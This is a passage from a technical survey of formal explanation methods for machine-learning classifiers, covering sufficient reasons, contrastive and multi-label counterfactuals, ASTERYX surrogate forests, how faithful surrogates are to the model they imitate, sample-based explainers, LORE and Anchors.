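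One could also compute a sufficient reason for the prediction at a point from any of these methods, which would extend the point to a whole region. For 22.6% of DiCE's points on XGBoost, this sufficient reason left out at least one feature that DiCE had changed, so that feature could have kept its old value. The same was true of 0.7% of the points from Growing Spheres and 99.2% of those from Wachter's method.

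Conjunctive counterfactuals are not model-agnostic, because their guarantee requires an encoding of the model, for example as a MaxSAT or MILP problem. The point methods, by contrast, can work from the model's outputs. With a black box, one could compute conjunctive counterfactuals for the surrogate forest, since the algorithm needs only the two kinds of search that ASTERYX's encoding already supports. The guarantee would then apply to the forest rather than the black box.

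### Why P and not Q?

With more than two classes, a change that alters the prediction may lead to a class the user didn't ask about. Ignatiev and colleagues let the user specify the target class. But someone who asks why a case is P and not Q may also want to know what distinguishes P from Q. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026), which studies such questions for knowledge bases, points out that a person given separate explanations for P and Q has to compare them without help, and that the explanations may have no features in common.

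Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, use three formulas, θ, θ′ and χ, to explain why P holds and not Q. The instance satisfies θ ∧ χ, which guarantees P and not Q, while θ′ ∧ χ guarantees Q and not P. Both sides share the context χ, and θ and θ′ contain the contrast. The three formulas together must be as short as possible, and ties are broken by choosing the longest χ.

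Their example is a large bird with a beak pouch, a white body, webbed feet and no grey wings. One classifier calls any bird with a beak pouch a pelican. Another calls a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a white body and webbed feet or a grey wing. Geibinger and colleagues define two versions of the question:

- In the first, θ ∧ χ has to describe the whole bird, so the answer gives the smallest change. Without the pouch, and if it were small, this bird would be a seagull.
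- In the second, θ ∧ χ only has to be a reason for P. The answer is that the bird is a pelican because of its pouch, and that a small bird with no pouch and a grey wing would be a seagull.

The second answer changes three attributes instead of two. It is chosen because "grey wing" is a shorter reason than "white body and webbed feet", even though this bird already has both of those features. The shortest reason therefore may not require the smallest change. When the instance has a value for every feature and Q means "not P", the first version gives a shortest contrastive explanation.

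Deciding whether there is an answer of a given size is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for most of the versions that Geibinger and colleagues study. They built a prototype with answer set programming, a form of logic programming suited to problems of this difficulty, and tried it on decision trees for three small data sets. One tree, which distinguishes species of iris, classified a flower as versicolor and not virginica because its petals were at most 1.65 cm wide, in the context of a length between 2.45 and 4.75 cm. In their discussion, they name greater length as the change that leads to virginica. According to the formulas they report, however, the decisive change is greater width, and longer petals alone would leave the flower classified as versicolor.

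### Several labels for one input

A multi-label classifier can assign several labels at once, unlike a multi-class classifier, which picks a single class. Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues extended ASTERYX to the multi-label case in *Symbolic Explanations for Multi-Label Classification* (2023). They train a separate surrogate forest for each label, encode each forest as its own formula, and find sufficient reasons and counterfactuals label by label. A user can ask about all the labels or only some of them. To explain several labels together, the method joins one explanation for each.

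One example is a four-star restaurant review that praises "delicious" quesadillas. The classifier assigns it only the label "food", out of food, service, ambience, deals and worthiness. The counterfactual for service and ambience adds the word "staff" and the phrase "great place".

Joining the explanations of individual labels does not always give a correct explanation of all the labels together. For example, if the first label is x₁ ∨ x₂, the second is x₂, and both features are 1, then x₁ = 1 is a sufficient reason for the first label and x₂ = 1 for the second. The two together are not minimal, because x₂ = 1 is sufficient for both labels. Joined counterfactuals may not produce the target labels at all. If the first label is x₁, the second is x₂ ∧ ¬x₁, and both features are 0, then flipping x₁ produces the first label and flipping x₂ produces the second, but flipping both produces only the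 first. A single formula for all the labels would avoid these errors. Its hard clauses would require the target labels for a counterfactual, and at least one label different from the prediction for a sufficient reason.

The review example also shows why domain constraints matter. It encodes the rating with three binary features, for one or two stars, three stars, and four or five stars. To reverse all five labels, Boumazouza and colleagues give a counterfactual that turns on the three-star feature but leaves the feature for four or five stars on too. No review can have both ratings, and a clause allowing only one would have ruled out this counterfactual.

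A label can sometimes be explained better by another label than by features. The 2023 paper adds the labels "odd", "even" and "prime" to the MNIST digits. A group of pixels does little to explain why an image counts as odd, whereas "because it is a 9" is easy to understand. Label-based explanations use such relationships between labels. If every input with the label "9" also has the label "odd", then whatever is sufficient for "9" is also sufficient for "odd". A solver can test this by searching for an input labeled "9" but not "odd". Boumazouza and colleagues also suggest checking the labels of inputs near the instance, which is easier but can miss exceptions. They did not test label-based explanations in their experiments.

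The experiments covered feature-based explanations on four data sets, with a 300-second time limit. Where there were two radii, the table gives averages for the smaller one. The counts are averages over the separate forests.

| Data set | Labels | Features | Surrogate accuracy | Counterfactuals | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 5 | 671 | 92.67% | 2,025 | 23,167 |
| MNIST with added labels | 13 | 784 | 93.97% | 4,971 | 11,956 |
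| IMDB film genres | 24 | 30 | 99.53% | 14 | 42 |
| Patient survey | 5 | 63 | 96.73% | 1,052 | not reported |

Finding one sufficient reason took at most 0.053 seconds on average, and finding one counterfactual took about a millisecond or less. Listing them all took up to about 20 seconds on average. Boumazouza and colleagues again say that the numbers of sufficient reasons and counterfactuals are of the same order of magnitude, but the Yelp reviews had more than 11 times as many sufficient reasons as counterfactuals. The MNIST figures for sufficient reasons may come from very few runs, since the average count and the average time are both exactly halfway between the minimum and the maximum, as they would be with only two runs.

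With several labels, the errors of the surrogate forests also accumulate, because an explanation of the whole prediction relies on every forest matching the black box. If the forests' errors were independent, all five for the Yelp reviews would match it on only about 68% of inputs, and all 13 for MNIST on about 45%.

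## Do explanations of the surrogate hold for the black box?

The solver gives exact answers about the forest, but the user wants to understand the black box, which the forest only imitates. Boumazouza and colleagues describe the formula as "(almost) equivalent" to the model. An error in the imitation can make either kind of explanation wrong, but it is much easier to detect in a counterfactual than in a sufficient reason.

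### How closely the forests imitate the black box

Fidelity is the share of inputs in a stated set for which the surrogate and the black box give the same prediction. In the ASTERYX experiments, the forests' average fidelity was 98% for the digit 0, 93% for 2, 99% for 5, 96% for 6 and 95% for 8. It was 99% on SPECT and 98% on MONKS, but only 82% on Breast-cancer. The forest in the voting example had a fidelity of 91.66%, about 11/12, so it may have been compared with the network on as few as 12 inputs and disagreed on one.

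Boumazouza and colleagues do not say whether they measured these figures on the forests' training data or on separate inputs. The lower figures suggest separate inputs, because ten deep trees usually reproduce nearly all the labels they learned from. Each image has about 200 neighbours, so holding some out would leave few inputs for testing. If a fifth of them, 40 inputs, were held out and the forest matched the black box on 38, its measured fidelity would be 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 83% to 99%. The average over many images is more reliable, but each explanation comes from a single forest.

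The figures should also be compared with a baseline. Only about one in ten MNIST images shows any given digit. If the neighbours have the same mix, a forest that always predicts "not a 2" already agrees with a good classifier about 90% of the time, which makes 93% less impressive. The actual forests did not always predict the same class, since every image had at least six counterfactuals. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, mentions computing fidelity separately for each class as one remedy for unbalanced data.

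Recent work on local surrogates tests them more thoroughly. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) compares the surrogate with the black box on 50,000 artificial inputs within a radius of the instance. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also measures fidelity on generated neighbours, and it checks whether the explanation stays stable despite the method's randomness and whether similar inputs get similar explanations. Both of these checks would be useful for ASTERYX. Training a random forest involves chance, so two forests with the same fidelity can give different explanations of the same prediction.

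A surrogate with high fidelity can also lose the gains in accuracy that distinguish a model from simpler ones. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found this in some surrogates of neural networks that predict numbers, and several surrogates predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data. Forests that imitate a classifier near one instance may behave differently, but they could lose accuracy in the same way if the few inputs on which they fail to match it are the difficult ones.

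### Why counterfactuals are easier to check

Making the change a counterfactual proposes gives one particular input, so a user can check the counterfactual by querying the black box on that input. The counterfactual is correct if the class changes, even if the forest is a poor surrogate elsewhere, and wrong otherwise.

Checking that the change is also minimal takes more queries, because the black box might respond to a smaller change that leaves the forest's prediction unchanged. In the voting example, the four counterfactuals are pairs of the features X₄, X₅, X₉ and X₁₂. Eight queries, one for each pair and one for each feature alone, are enough to check whether all four change the black box's prediction and are minimal. A change of 20 pixels, however, contains more than a million smaller ones. Someone who only wants a change that works can skip the minimality check.

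Even when fidelity is 95%, fewer than 95% of the counterfactuals may pass. Fidelity is an average over the neighbours, but a counterfactual lies at the forest's boundary between the classes, since undoing any part of the change restores the old class. The forest and the black box are most likely to disagree near this boundary. An image with a few flipped pixels may also be unlike anything in the forest's training data.

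A sufficient reason covers every way of filling in the other features. If it fixes k of an image's 784 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴⁻ᵏ completions, or about 10²⁰⁶ for k = 100, while the forest learned from only about 200 neighbours. A single completion that the black box classifies differently refutes the reason, but no feasible number of queries can confirm it. With few features, every completion can be checked. For example, the reason {X₄ = 0, X₅ = 0} leaves 14 votes free, so a computer can run all 16,384 completions through the network.

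Fidelity does give a limited guarantee for sufficient reasons. Let p be the share of neighbours that have all the feature values in the reason. The forest assigns class 0 to each of them, so whenever the black box assigns class 1 to one, the two models disagree. The share of exceptions among these neighbours is therefore at most

(1 − fidelity) / p.

If fidelity is 95% and a reason fits half the neighbours, at most 10% of the neighbours it fits can be exceptions. If the reason fits only one neighbour in 20, every neighbour it fits could be an exception. Long reasons tend to fit few neighbours, so they have the weakest guarantee.

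### A tree that fits its data but gives false explanations

*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) gives a small example in which both kinds of explanation fail. The black box has four binary features, so a table can list all 16 inputs. A standard algorithm learned a decision tree from seven of them. In all seven, x₁ equals the class, so the tree predicts x₁.

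| Input x₁x₂x₃x₄ | Black box | Tree | In the sample? | Input x₁x₂x₃x₄ | Black box | Tree | In the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | yes | 1000 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0001 | 0 | 0 | no | 1001 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0010 | 0 | 0 | yes | 1010 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0011 | 0 | 0 | yes | 1011 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0100 | 0 | 0 | no | 1100 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0101 | 1 | 0 | no | 1101 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0110 | 0 | 0 | yes | 1110 | 1 | 1 | no |
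| 0111 | 1 | 0 | no | 1111 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The tree's fidelity is 100% on the seven inputs in the sample, but only four out of nine on the rest.

Both models assign class 1 to the instance (1, 1, 1, 1). According to the tree, x₁ = 1 is a sufficient reason, and flipping x₁ is the only counterfactual. Neither explanation holds for the black box, which assigns class 0 to (1, 0, 1, 1), even though x₁ = 1, and class 1 to (0, 1, 1, 1), where only x₁ is flipped.

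The black box has two sufficient reasons, {x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1} and {x₂ = 1, x₄ = 1}, and two counterfactuals. One flips x₂ alone, and the other flips x₁ and x₄ together. The tree never tests x₂, so it misses the shortest counterfactual. Querying the black box on the tree's counterfactuals cannot reveal the omission.

Marques-Silva and colleagues point out that any algorithm that learns a tree has to make assumptions about inputs outside its sample, and that these may be wrong. They avoid the problem by computing explanations directly from the sampled rows. The example is harsh in that its sample included none of the four inputs that differ from the instance in a single feature, whereas ASTERYX tries to sample near the instance. But for an image with 784 pixels, 200 neighbours cannot include even all the images that differ in one pixel.

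### Checks and repairs

The check that requires the least computation is to query the black box on every listed counterfactual and discard those that do not change its prediction. For the digit 8, this takes fewer than 5,000 queries per image on average. Flipping each feature of the instance on its own is also worthwhile. This takes 784 queries for an image and finds every counterfactual that changes a single feature, including any that the forest missed. In the example above, it would find the flip of x₂.

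One can test a sufficient reason on the black box by keeping its feature values fixed, filling in the others at random and querying the model. If the reason fails on a share p of such completions, N independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. This is at least 5% only if p is at most about 3/N. So if 300 draws reveal no exception, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, and 3,000 draws without an exception lower this bound to about 0.1%. Someone who tests 100 reasons and wants all the bounds to hold together with 95% confidence has to use about 7.6/N instead of 3/N.

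In the four-feature example, three of the eight completions of x₁ = 1 have class 0. Ten random draws would have a less than 1% chance of missing all three.

The bound applies only to the distribution that produced the draws. Suppose a reason fixes 100 pixels and each of the other 684 is black or white with equal probability. A completion then differs from the instance in 342 pixels on average, while the neighbours in the experiments differ in at most 250. Nearly every draw would be random noise from outside the neighbourhood. Flipping fewer pixels at a time tests the reason on more relevant inputs. So does using real images that have the required values, though there may be few of them.

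A reason that passes is only known to hold with high probability, not to be sufficient. The same is true of the rules that Anchors produces, which Shih and colleagues call a probabilistic extension of sufficient reasons. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on anchors, also uses sampling, because nobody can compute the probability exactly for an arbitrary model. It uses Hoeffding bounds, which also work when some draws fail but are looser when none do. After 300 draws without an exception, a Hoeffding bound guarantees only that the failure rate is below about 7%.

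Failed checks provide new training data. In the four-feature example, querying the black box on the tree's counterfactual, 0111, shows that it has class 1, and sampling completions of x₁ = 1 may turn up 1011 with class 0. If we add these two inputs to the seven and grow a new tree that still tests x₁ first, the tree matches the black box on 15 of the 16 inputs, and its explanations of (1, 1, 1, 1) are exactly the true ones. Larger models will usually need several rounds, and each new forest has its own list of explanations to check.

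The only way to guarantee that explanations of the surrogate hold for the black box is to encode the black box itself, which requires access to its inner workings and a formula small enough for the solver. Boumazouza and colleagues could have tested the forests' sufficient reasons this way on the binarized networks in the digit experiments, with one solver call per reason if the formulas were manageable, but they do not report such a test.

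### Tests of LIME, SHAP and Anchors

Other researchers have tested explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchors in this way. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, trained boosted trees (XGBoost, 50 trees per class) on five data sets, wrote them as constraints, and used LIME and Anchors to explain every distinct instance. A solver then searched for an exception to each explanation.

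One of their examples is a model that sorts animals into seven classes. It classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors gives four reasons: the animal has no hair, teeth or fins, and produces no milk. A toad in the same data set also matches this description, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

Ignatiev and colleagues also repaired such explanations. They used the usual deletion procedure but tried deleting the original explanation's values last, to keep as many of them as possible. For the pit viper, the repaired explanation was no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. This rules out every exception but uses six features instead of four.

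The table shows how many explanations the solver refuted. The last two columns give the average number of features in Anchors' explanations before and after incorrect explanations were repaired and superfluous features were removed from correct ones.

| Data set | Instances | LIME refuted | Anchors refuted | Features, Anchors | Features, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
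| Lending (bad loans) | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German (credit risk) | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

On the German credit data, a correct reason needed about four times as many features as Anchors gave. Short explanations are easier to read, but on four of the five data sets they were usually too short to guarantee the prediction.

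This test is strict because a single exception among all possible inputs counts as a failure. LIME returns feature weights, not a set of features presented as sufficient. Ignatiev and colleagues had to set the number of features it returned, and used the size of a correct explanation. Anchors is designed only to find explanations that hold with high probability. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), which reports the same figures for Anchors, concedes that some of the inputs the test covers may be impossible in practice.

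*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) measured how much this matters. It extracted rules that held throughout the training data and had the solver ignore inputs that broke them. On average, the rules were more than 99% accurate on separate test data. The experiments covered three types of model and 62 versions of 24 data sets. The table shows the average share of correct explanations, first with all inputs allowed and then with the rules applied.

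| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchors | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

Many of the exceptions were thus inputs that would probably never occur. But even with the rules, more than a quarter of Anchors' explanations failed. SHAP did best, partly because the study included every feature whose score supported the prediction in its explanations, and a longer list is more likely to be sufficient. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods contained unnecessary features.

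The rules shortened sufficient reasons but lengthened contrastive explanations. For decision lists on the Adult data, the smallest sufficient reasons shrank from an average of 7.5 features to 3.7, while the smallest contrastive explanations grew from 1.0 to 1.6. In extreme cases, the number of features that had to change rose from one to 14 or 15. A counterfactual can therefore pass the query test and still be useless, because the black box also classifies inputs that no real person could match.

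Anchors can also miss its own, weaker target. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) tested it on decision trees, requiring explanations that keep the prediction with 95% probability. Anchors did not produce explanations that were both precise and short, whether it sampled from the data or uniformly. Its explanations often included features that the tree did not test for that instance.

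None of these studies tested ASTERYX. It finds sufficient reasons by exhaustive search instead of sampling, so they hold without exception in the forest. They may still have exceptions in the black box, and the tests of the other methods show that such exceptions can be very common when an explanation is based on a limited sample.

### The defence by local faithfulness

Boumazouza and colleagues list local faithfulness among the advantages of ASTERYX. As with LIME, the surrogate only has to be correct for cases similar to the one being explained.

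This is a good defence for counterfactuals. In the digit experiments, five votes out of ten were enough for class 1. A minimal change alters only pixels that the five winning trees test, and each tree tests at most 24 pixels on the way to a leaf. No counterfactual flips more than 120 pixels, so all of them lie within the radius of 250 where the forest is meant to imitate the black box.

This also helps the sufficient reasons in one respect, because it means they do not depend on how the forest classifies images far outside the neighbourhood. The solver searches for exceptions among all possible images, but a hard constraint limiting the search to the radius would exclude no counterfactual. By the hitting-set duality, the list of sufficient reasons would then stay the same.

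But more than 10²⁰⁰ images differ from a given image in at most 250 pixels, so even the neighbourhood is too large for a sample of about 200 to rule out many exceptions, however high the average fidelity. On the three smaller data sets, the neighbourhood was the whole input space, so the defence does not apply. Where it does apply, it supports only the claim that these feature values keep the prediction the same for most inputs like those in the sample, which is weaker than the definition of a sufficient reason requires.

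*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) represents a local explanation as a region around the instance and a simple classifier that imitates the black box there. The local loss is the share of data points in the region on which the classifier and the black box disagree. For ASTERYX, the simple classifier would be the forest, and the local loss would be one minus the forest's fidelity on real data within the radius. A region that contains only the instance has no loss but explains nothing. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider a low loss necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation, because an explanation can match the model closely and still mislead.

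They ask whether outsiders can verify the loss from only a random collection of cases, each with its decision and explanation. The number of cases needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the data in the smallest region. If that region contains one case in a million, outsiders need on the order of a million cases for a reasonable chance of seeing another one there.

Sometimes an explanation can be accurate only over a small region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three concentric spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in another. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball-shaped region either has a loss of at least one sixth or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, that is less than a billionth of the data. The result applies to linear explanations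 of numerical data. A forest could follow the curved boundary more closely, but it would need enough examples near the instance to learn the boundary's shape.

Their auditors cannot query the model on inputs they choose, but ASTERYX depends on such queries. A bank that uses ASTERYX can test a counterfactual on the model before sending it to a refused applicant. The applicant usually has no access to the model and can test the counterfactual only by changing the file and applying again.

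## Which other methods explain a black box by reasons and counterfactuals?

ASTERYX labels about 200 neighbours of an image with the black box's predictions, trains a forest on them and explains the forest. One can also compute explanations directly from the labelled inputs, without a forest. Other methods use a single decision tree as the surrogate, or look for one short rule that holds for most inputs. All of these methods need only the model's inputs and predictions, but their explanations apply to different sets of inputs.

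### Explanations from a sample

In 2023, Martin Cooper and Leila Amgoud proposed computing sufficient reasons from a finite sample S of labeled inputs, which can come from training data, queries to the model, or both. Marques-Silva and colleagues added contrastive explanations and faster algorithms in 2025. Their paper also contains the four-feature example of a misleading tree.

The definitions of sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations stay the same, except that ∀x becomes ∀x ∈ S and ∃x becomes ∃x ∈ S. Only inputs in the sample count as exceptions to a reason or as evidence that a change works. Finding the explanations takes four steps and no formula for the model:

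1. Keep only the rows of the sample whose class differs from that of the instance.
2. For each of these rows, note the features in which it differs from the instance.
3. Discard every set of features that contains another one. The remaining sets are the contrastive explanations.
4. Compute their minimal hitting sets, which are the sufficient reasons.

In the four-feature example, the instance is (1, 1, 1, 1) and has class 1. Four of the seven rows in the sample have class 0:

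| Row | Differs from the instance in | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | no |
| 0010 | x₁, x₂, x₄ | no |
| 0011 | x₁, x₂ | yes |
| 0110 | x₁, x₄ | yes |

The contrastive explanations are therefore {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₄}. Any set that hits both must contain either x₁ or both x₂ and x₄, so the sufficient reasons are {x₁} and {x₂, x₄}. For the decision tree trained on the same seven rows, {x₁} was the only sufficient reason and the only contrastive explanation.

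Nine of all 16 rows have class 0. One of the new class-0 rows, 1011, differs from the instance only in x₂, so {x₁, x₂} is no longer a minimal contrastive explanation. The contrastive explanations are now {x₂} and {x₁, x₄}, and the sufficient reasons are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₄}. These are the true explanations of the black box because the sample now contains every possible input.

### Why more data lengthen reasons and shorten contrastive explanations

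A reason has to rule out every row of the other class, so it may need more features when a new row of that class is added, as {x₁} did when 1011 was added. A contrastive explanation needs only one row of that class as evidence. New rows cannot invalidate it, but they may show that a smaller change is enough. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore call sample-based reasons optimistic and sample-based contrastive explanations pessimistic. New rows with the same class as the instance affect neither. In the example, adding 1011 alone would have corrected all the explanations.

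Even a small sample gives some information about the whole input space. Feature values that suffice for all inputs also suffice for the sample, so every true reason contains a sample-based one. Every sample-based contrastive explanation contains a true one. If the features are binary and the labels come from the black box, changing the features in a sample-based contrastive explanation produces a row of the sample that the black box has already assigned to the other class. A surrogate's counterfactuals still have to be checked against the black box.

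However, these counterfactuals can be very long. A sample of 200 neighbours of a digit image gives at most 200 counterfactuals, and each may involve up to 250 pixels, whereas a counterfactual from the forest never flips more than 120. The reasons, on the other hand, can be too short. Suppose that 100 of the neighbours have the other class and that each differs from the image in a random third of its pixels. The probability that one of these neighbours matches the image on 12 randomly chosen pixels is (2/3)¹², or 0.8%, so on average fewer than one of the 100 does. Some set of 12 pixels therefore distinguishes the image from all 100 and counts as sufficient on the sample, although 12 pixels are unlikely to determine the prediction for every image that shares them.

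Numerical features need some preparation because Marques-Silva and colleagues treat any two unequal values as different, however close. If nobody else in the sample earns exactly 31,402 a year, that income alone is a sufficient reason for the applicant's refusal. Grouping incomes into ranges first makes this less likely.

### What the computation costs

For m features and n rows, comparing every row with the instance takes O(mn) time, or time proportional to m times n. The row with the fewest differences gives a smallest contrastive explanation. Listing all contrastive explanations, of which there are at most n, takes O(mn²) time because the algorithm compares the rows with each other.

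Finding one reason also takes O(mn), an improvement on Cooper and Amgoud's O(m²n). The algorithm starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time, as the deletion procedure for formulas does, but with counters instead of a solver. Each row has a counter for how many of the remaining features hit it. If dropping a feature reduces a counter to zero, the algorithm puts the feature back. With the two contrastive explanations {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₄}, both counters start at 2. Dropping x₁ lowers both to 1. Dropping x₂ would then lower one of them to 0, so x₂ stays. The algorithm can drop x₃ but must keep x₄, which leaves {x₂, x₄}. If it tries x₁ last, it finds {x₁} instead.

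Finding a smallest reason is NP-hard. This is the set cover problem of covering a collection of elements with as few of the available sets as possible. The elements are the rows of the other class, and each feature covers the rows in which it differs from the instance. Marques-Silva and colleagues solve it with a MaxSAT solver. In the example, the hard clauses are p₁ ∨ p₂ and p₁ ∨ p₄, where pᵢ means that the reason contains xᵢ, and the soft clauses ¬p₁ to ¬p₄ keep the reason short. The solver makes only p₁ true.

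The algorithms were timed on 30 data sets with 1,000 to more than a million rows and 10 to 250 features, using ten random instances from each. The times for finding reasons do not include listing the contrastive explanations, a step that had to be done first.

| Task | Longest time (s) |
|---|---|
| One contrastive explanation | 16.3 |
| All contrastive explanations | 31,176 |
| One sufficient reason | 71.3 |
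| One smallest sufficient reason | 66.8 |
| 10,000 sufficient reasons | 139.2 |

Listing the contrastive explanations took more than eight and a half hours in the slowest case, but only seven data sets needed over 250 seconds. Finding a smallest reason is NP-hard, but in practice it was no slower than finding an arbitrary one. Marques-Silva and colleagues explained the data sets directly, without querying a trained model. They measured only running times, so the experiment does not show how often the reasons fail outside the sample.

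### Contradictory reasons

Sufficient reasons derived from a sample can contradict each other. In the seven-row sample, x₁ = 1 is a sufficient reason for 1111 having class 1, and x₃ = 1 with x₄ = 0 is a sufficient reason for 0110 having class 0. The input 1010 has all three values, so the two reasons imply that it belongs to both classes. True sufficient reasons cannot contradict each other like this, because the black box gives each input only one class.

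Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, studied which properties a sample-based method can have at the same time. They define ten, which they call axioms:

- **Feasibility.** An explanation contains only feature values of the instance.
- **Validity.** No row of the sample has all these values but a different class.
- **Success.** Every instance gets at least one explanation.
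- **Coherence.** Explanations of different classes never fit the same input.
- **Irreducibility.** Leaving out any value would let in a row of another class.
- **Completeness.** The method returns every set of the instance's values that is valid on the sample.
- **Monotonicity.** More data never remove an explanation.
- **Counter-monotonicity.** More data never add one.
- **Strong irreducibility** and **strong completeness.** These are defined like irreducibility and completeness, but the exceptions may come from anywhere in the input space.

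No method can satisfy feasibility, success, coherence and irreducibility together. The proof uses three rows with two features, where 01 has class 0, 10 has class 1 and 00 has class 2. For the row 01, the value x₁ = 0 is not enough, because 00 shares it, so the only minimal reason is x₂ = 1. Likewise, the only minimal reason for the row 10 is x₁ = 1. Both reasons fit the input 11, but they imply different classes. A method must therefore leave one of the two rows unexplained, add an unnecessary value to a reason or allow the contradiction.

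Minimal reasons that are valid and always available cannot satisfy either monotonicity axiom. Both axioms failed when the number of rows grew from 7 to 16, because {x₁} disappeared from the list and {x₁, x₂} joined it.

Amgoud and colleagues would give up irreducibility. They argue that success is required because laws increasingly entitle people to an explanation, and that contradictory explanations cannot all be correct. They test this choice on a data set of 101 zoo animals with 16 features and seven classes. A minimal reason why the antelope is a mammal is that it gives milk, and one why the crow is a bird is that it has feathers. These reasons would contradict each other for an animal that gives milk and has feathers.

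One coherent method, the "irrefutable" explainer, keeps only sets of values that don't clash with any valid set for another class. For the antelope, it returns a reason that is safe but explains almost nothing, since it includes 14 of the 16 features, among them that the animal is not venomous and does not fly.

The other solution is to use a decision tree as a surrogate. A tree can always fit every row of the sample, by overfitting if necessary, and reasons that hold for the whole tree cannot contradict each other. For the zoo data, the tree tests for milk first. The antelope's reason is still milk, and the crow's is now feathers and no milk. Both the irrefutable explainer and the tree take polynomial time.

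Amgoud and colleagues also prove a converse. If a coherent collection of valid reasons covers the sample, then some classifier agrees with the black box on every row, and all these reasons hold for it without exception. Coherent explanations of the whole sample therefore always explain some surrogate, even if nobody has trained it.

ASTERYX is only partly coherent. Explanations from the same forest cannot contradict each other, but ASTERYX trains a new forest for each instance, so the reasons it gives for two applicants can. Using one forest for everyone would prevent this, but that forest would have to approximate the black box over a much larger area.

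### LORE: a rule and counterfactual rules from a local tree

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues introduced LORE in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), three years before ASTERYX. The two methods have the same general structure. LORE generates neighbours of the instance, labels them with the black box and trains a surrogate on them. The surrogate is a single decision tree, so LORE can read the explanations from the tree's paths without a solver.

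They generate the neighbours with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects, recombines and randomly alters candidates. It starts with copies of the instance x. In each round, it keeps the candidates z with the highest fitness, swaps feature values between some of them and replaces other values at random. To find neighbours with the same class as x, it uses the fitness

[b(z) = b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [z = x],

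where b is the black box, d is a distance between 0 and 1, and a bracket counts as 1 if the condition in it is true and as 0 otherwise. A second run rewards a different class instead. After ten rounds, LORE has about 1,000 neighbours, half from each run, and many of them lie near the boundary between the classes. This matters because a sample drawn at random around an instance may contain hardly any inputs of the other class.

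Guidotti and colleagues illustrate the next step with a 22-year-old clerk who has an income of 800 and is refused a loan. The path through the tree gives the rule

age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income ≤ 900 → deny.

Four paths lead to a loan. LORE counts how many conditions of each path the applicant fails and keeps the paths with the lowest count:

| Path to a loan | Conditions failed | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
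| age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income > 900 | 1 | yes |
| 17 < age ≤ 25, job = other | 1 | yes |
| age > 25, job = other, income ≤ 1,500 | 2 | no |
| age > 25, income > 1,500 | 2 | no |

So the applicant would get the loan with an income just above 900 or with a different type of job. A counterfactual rule like this describes a range of inputs, not just one point.

LORE's rules need not be minimal, so they are not always sufficient reasons in the strict sense. The rule for the refusal includes a condition on age, but a clerk with an income of at most 900 cannot get a loan by any of the four paths at any age. A deletion pass would have removed that condition. LORE also omits counterfactuals that are minimal but longer than the shortest ones. For the function κ = (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ x₃ and the instance (0, 0, 0), it would report flipping x₃ but not flipping x₁ and x₂ together.

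Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three data sets about income, reoffending and credit, with support vector machines, random forests and neural networks as black boxes. The tree matched the black box almost perfectly on the neighbours used to train it, with an average F1 score of 0.993 (1 means complete agreement). The two agreed on 96.2% of the instances being explained but only 58.8% of the counterfactual instances, so about four in ten of the proposed changes did not have the effect on the black box that the tree predicted.

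This supports the earlier point that counterfactuals fail more often than a surrogate's overall fidelity suggests. LORE changes a number until it just passes the tree's threshold, so a small error in the threshold is enough to make the counterfactual wrong. The genetic algorithm did help. Agreement was 49.4% with random neighbours added to the nearest real cases and 34.9% with the nearest real cases alone.

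In the same experiments, a single surrogate tree for all the test cases in the credit data reached an F1 score of only 0.571, compared with 0.988 for the local trees. Pedreschi (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, suggests merging local explanations into a description of the whole model. Merging would have to resolve any contradictions between the local rules.

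### Anchors: rules with high precision

Anchors looks for a rule that keeps the prediction the same for most of the inputs that fit it, rather than all. A rule's precision is the probability that a random input that fits it gets the same class from the black box as the instance. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that fit it. A user sets a minimum precision, such as 95%, and Anchors tries to find a rule that reaches it with high coverage.

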